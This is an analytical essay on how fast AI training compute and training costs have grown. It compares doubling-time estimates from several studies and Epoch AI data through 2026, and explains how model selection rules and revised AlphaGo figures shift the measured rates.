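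Newer figures may have made the choice unnecessary. In 2024, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master were both on the list of models above 10^23 FLOP. A later table from Epoch AI, which includes models up to September 2025, lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20, lower by factors of at least 150 and 290. Epoch AI gives no reason for the change. It may no longer count the simulated games, but this is a guess.

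With the new figures, neither system set a record. Among the models in that table, AlphaGo Zero ranked fifth at its release and AlphaGo Master tenth. Repeating the two-line fit with current data should therefore give a result close to 4.2x, even with both systems included. But if Epoch AI changes the figures back, the recent rate could drop again even if no models are added.

### Why three studies disagreed

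Between 2018 and 2022, three studies of the same field gave very different doubling times.

| Study | Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI and Compute* (2018) | 2012 to 2018 | 15 | 3.4 months | 11.5x |
| Lyzhov (2021) | 2018 to 2020 | The same 15 plus 7 newer ones | Over 2 years | Under 1.4x |
| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | 2010 to 2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 4.4x |

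The studies differ in both selection and period. To separate the two, Sevilla and colleagues refitted their own dataset over OpenAI's period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to the game-playing system AlphaZero in December 2017. Their 31 systems from that period gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4.

A comparison of slopes, in orders of magnitude per year, shows how much each factor contributes:

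- OpenAI's 15 systems, 2012 to 2017: 1.06
- Sevilla and colleagues' 31 systems, same window: 0.98
- Sevilla and colleagues' 93 systems, September 2012 to February 2022: 0.63

Changing the systems lowers the slope by 0.09, and changing the period lowers it by another 0.34, about 80% of the total difference. The comparison probably understates how much selection can change the slope, since both teams looked for important systems and so would have picked many of the same ones. The 31-system estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months that includes the full-period estimate of 5.7 months.

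From December 2017 to February 2022, compute in the same dataset doubled every 4.5 months. The doubling time is therefore shorter in each half of the period than the 5.7 months measured over the whole. This is possible because the trend lines for the two halves don't meet. The first ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the second starts about 20 times lower, at about 5 × 10^19. The first window closes just after the AlphaGo systems, whose high estimates pull up the end of its line, and the second opens with many smaller models. Splitting the data at that date makes growth look fast in both halves, so some of the apparent effect of the period comes from where the window ends.

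Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations for the disagreement: either a single trend slowed down after 2017, or a separate group of very large models emerged in late 2015. They preferred the second, partly because the doubling time for ordinary models was similar before and after 2017 (4.5 and 4.2 months), while for the large models it rose from 3.0 to 8.7 months. The first explanation looks stronger now, because Epoch AI has since dropped the rule that separated the two groups, and the slowdown appears in the top 10 with or without AlphaGo.

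Lyzhov's result depended on AlphaGo Zero more than the other two results did. According to Sevilla and colleagues, he found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which came out two and a half years earlier, so compute grew by about 1.2x per year. At the growth rate OpenAI measured, the largest model of May 2020 would have used almost 600 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

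With the lower AlphaGo figures in the table from Epoch AI, the record from September 2016 to May 2018 belongs to Google's translation system, at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. The increases between a few landmark models then look like this:

| From | To | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (September 2012) | Google's translation system (September 2016) | 14,000x | 11x |
| Google's translation system | GPT-3 (May 2020) | 47x | 2.9x |
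| GPT-3 | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 1,600x | 4.2x |

These growth rates are calculated between pairs of points, so they are rougher than fitted trends, but they are fairly consistent with all three studies. OpenAI's rate of 11.5x was about right up to 2016, even with AlphaGo excluded. Lyzhov was right that growth then slowed, but starting from AlphaGo Zero made it look as if growth had nearly stopped. Sevilla and colleagues' 4.4x averages the fast and slow periods.

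*AI and Compute* reported that compute in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, and OpenAI put that figure in the title of its chart from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. But according to Epoch AI's newer figures, AlphaGo Zero used only about 1,400 times as much compute as AlexNet.

### A prediction about larger samples

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues predicted that a larger dataset would contain a higher share of small experiments. Because compute for small models was growing faster in their data, they expected the higher share to shorten the doubling time for recent years.

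Two years later, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 study. Measured growth was 4.1x per year instead of 4.4x, so the doubling time rose from 5.6 to 5.9 months. This change was in the opposite direction from the prediction, but well within the margin of error. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adding models, because the new sample covered two more years as well.

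The prediction was wrong because it assumed that the largest models were growing more slowly than the others, which was true only under the distance rule chosen in 2022. Under the top-10 rule, the largest models grew faster, at 5.3x compared with 4.1x for all notable models. Adding small models would therefore be expected to slow measured growth, and it did.

The rate has since gone back up. With 428 notable models, the latest from September 2025, Epoch AI found growth of 4.7x per year (4.3x to 5.2x). The headline on the page reporting this estimate still gives 4.4x, as did the insight on Epoch AI's main data page in September 2025. The 4.7x figure is the better one to quote because it comes with a sample size and an interval.

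The rise from 4.1x to 4.7x is large for 95 more estimates and 16 more months. Each figure is outside the other's 90% interval. Compute may really have grown faster in 2024 and 2025, when xAI released Grok 3 and Grok 4. But by then Epoch AI had also added the cost test for notable models, which adds expensive recent models, and had revised some old estimates, including AlphaGo's. An analyst could separate these causes by refitting the new file only up to May 2024, and again without the models that qualify on cost alone.

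### Growth in training costs

Selection affects cost trends similarly. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the top 10 models had grown 2.4x per year since 2016 (2.0x to 2.9x), based on 41 models. Their distance rule gave slower growth, as a distance rule did for compute in the 2024 comparison, although both studies drew on the same database.

Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips changed the growth rate more than changing N did. Google trains its models on these chips but doesn't sell them, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate the chips' prices. Excluding the models reduced the sample from 41 to 22 and raised the growth rate to 3.0x per year (2.4x to 3.7x). It is hard to tell how much of that increase comes from removing uncertain prices and how much from removing a large part of Google's output.

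The difference matters for forecasts. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's cost at $40 million and projected that the most expensive model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Growth of 3.0x per year would make that about $2.6 billion. As a rough check, growth from GPT-4's cost would reach about $300 million by July 2025 at 2.4x per year and about $510 million at 3.0x, while Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million. The higher rate came closer, but Grok 4 is one model, and xAI trained it on the kind of chips that the smaller sample covers.

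The measured growth in the price of buying the hardware also depended on which models had usable data. The price grew 2.5x per year across 40 models, but Cottier and colleagues' figures for training cost and training time implied about 2x. They attribute the difference to the calculations using different sets of models.

By November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth in training costs at 3.5x per year. It gives this figure in a discussion of frontier language models since 2020, so it may well cover a different group of models and a different period from the 2.4x figure. The difference between the two rates therefore does not show that spending has started to grow faster.

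### Estimates up to 2026

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, reports the most current figure for frontier language models, which is growth of 5x per year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The central figure matches the 5.0x that Epoch AI found in 2024, even though it then selected the top 10 language models and now selects the top 5.

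The interval is narrower than in 2024 but still wide. Five years of growth at 6x a year gives 7.6 times as much compute as five years at 4x. This is more than the sixfold gap between the distance rule and the top 10, so ordinary statistical error could throw off a forecast for 2031 about as much as choosing the wrong rule.

The dashboard's trend may also cover less of 2026 than its date suggests. Epoch AI puts the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at 5x per year. Both numbers are rounded, but they imply that the fitted trend stops around the end of 2025 or early in 2026.

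Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run in a summary written in July 2026 or later (it links to survey data from that month). If the record had grown 5x per year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either developers have trained much larger models without publishing enough to estimate their training compute, or the largest runs have been growing more slowly.

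Some evidence suggests slower growth. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, under a fifth of Grok 4's total, and backslashN quotes Anthropic's post as adding that many used considerably less. Kaplan published this a month after the dashboard's update, so the 5x estimate doesn't include it. According to Epoch AI, growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has also slowed, from roughly 6x per year in 2023 to about 2.5x per year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while if companies train for longer or give one model a larger share of their chips, but not indefinitely.

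Claude models below 10^26 FLOP could still count as frontier models, because compute falls quickly down the ranking. In Epoch AI's table of notable models up to September 2025, the fifth-largest is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a 2023 model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or a tenth of Grok 4's compute. A Claude model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have ranked fourth. With so few models at the top, one disclosure or revised estimate can noticeably change the recent trend, as the AlphaGo systems did for the years after 2018.

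### Which rate answers which question

The best-supported figures for how fast the largest training runs have grown in recent years are 4.2x for the top 10 since 2018 and 5x for the top language models since 2020. Intervals are at the 90% level, except the one for the top 10 since 2018, which covers 80% of resamples.

| Rule | Sample | Growth per year | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 428 models, 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7x (4.3x to 5.2x) | How fast has compute grown for important models of all sizes? |
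| Top 10 at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) | How fast did the largest training runs grow over the whole deep learning period? |
| Top 10 at release | Since 2018 | 4.2x (3.7x to 4.6x) | How fast have the largest runs grown since the early surge ended? |
| Top 5 language models | Since 2020 | 5x (4x to 6x) | How fast are the largest language models growing? |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x (7.4x to 12.2x) | How quickly did language models catch up with the largest systems? |
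| 2022 distance rule | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7x (3.4x to 4.0x) | How does newer data compare with the 2022 study's large-scale models? |
| One company's largest models | OpenAI, August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x (2.5x to 10.2x) | How fast has a single developer scaled up? |
| Flagship GPT models | 5 models | 10.9x (4.0x to 62.6x) | How much did one product line grow from a small start? |
| Well-known systems with high compute | 15 systems, 2012 to 2018 | 11.5x | How fast did the most ambitious early projects grow? |
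| Training cost of the top 10 | 41 models, October 2015 to December 2023 | 2.4x (2.0x to 2.9x) | How fast did spending on the largest runs grow? |
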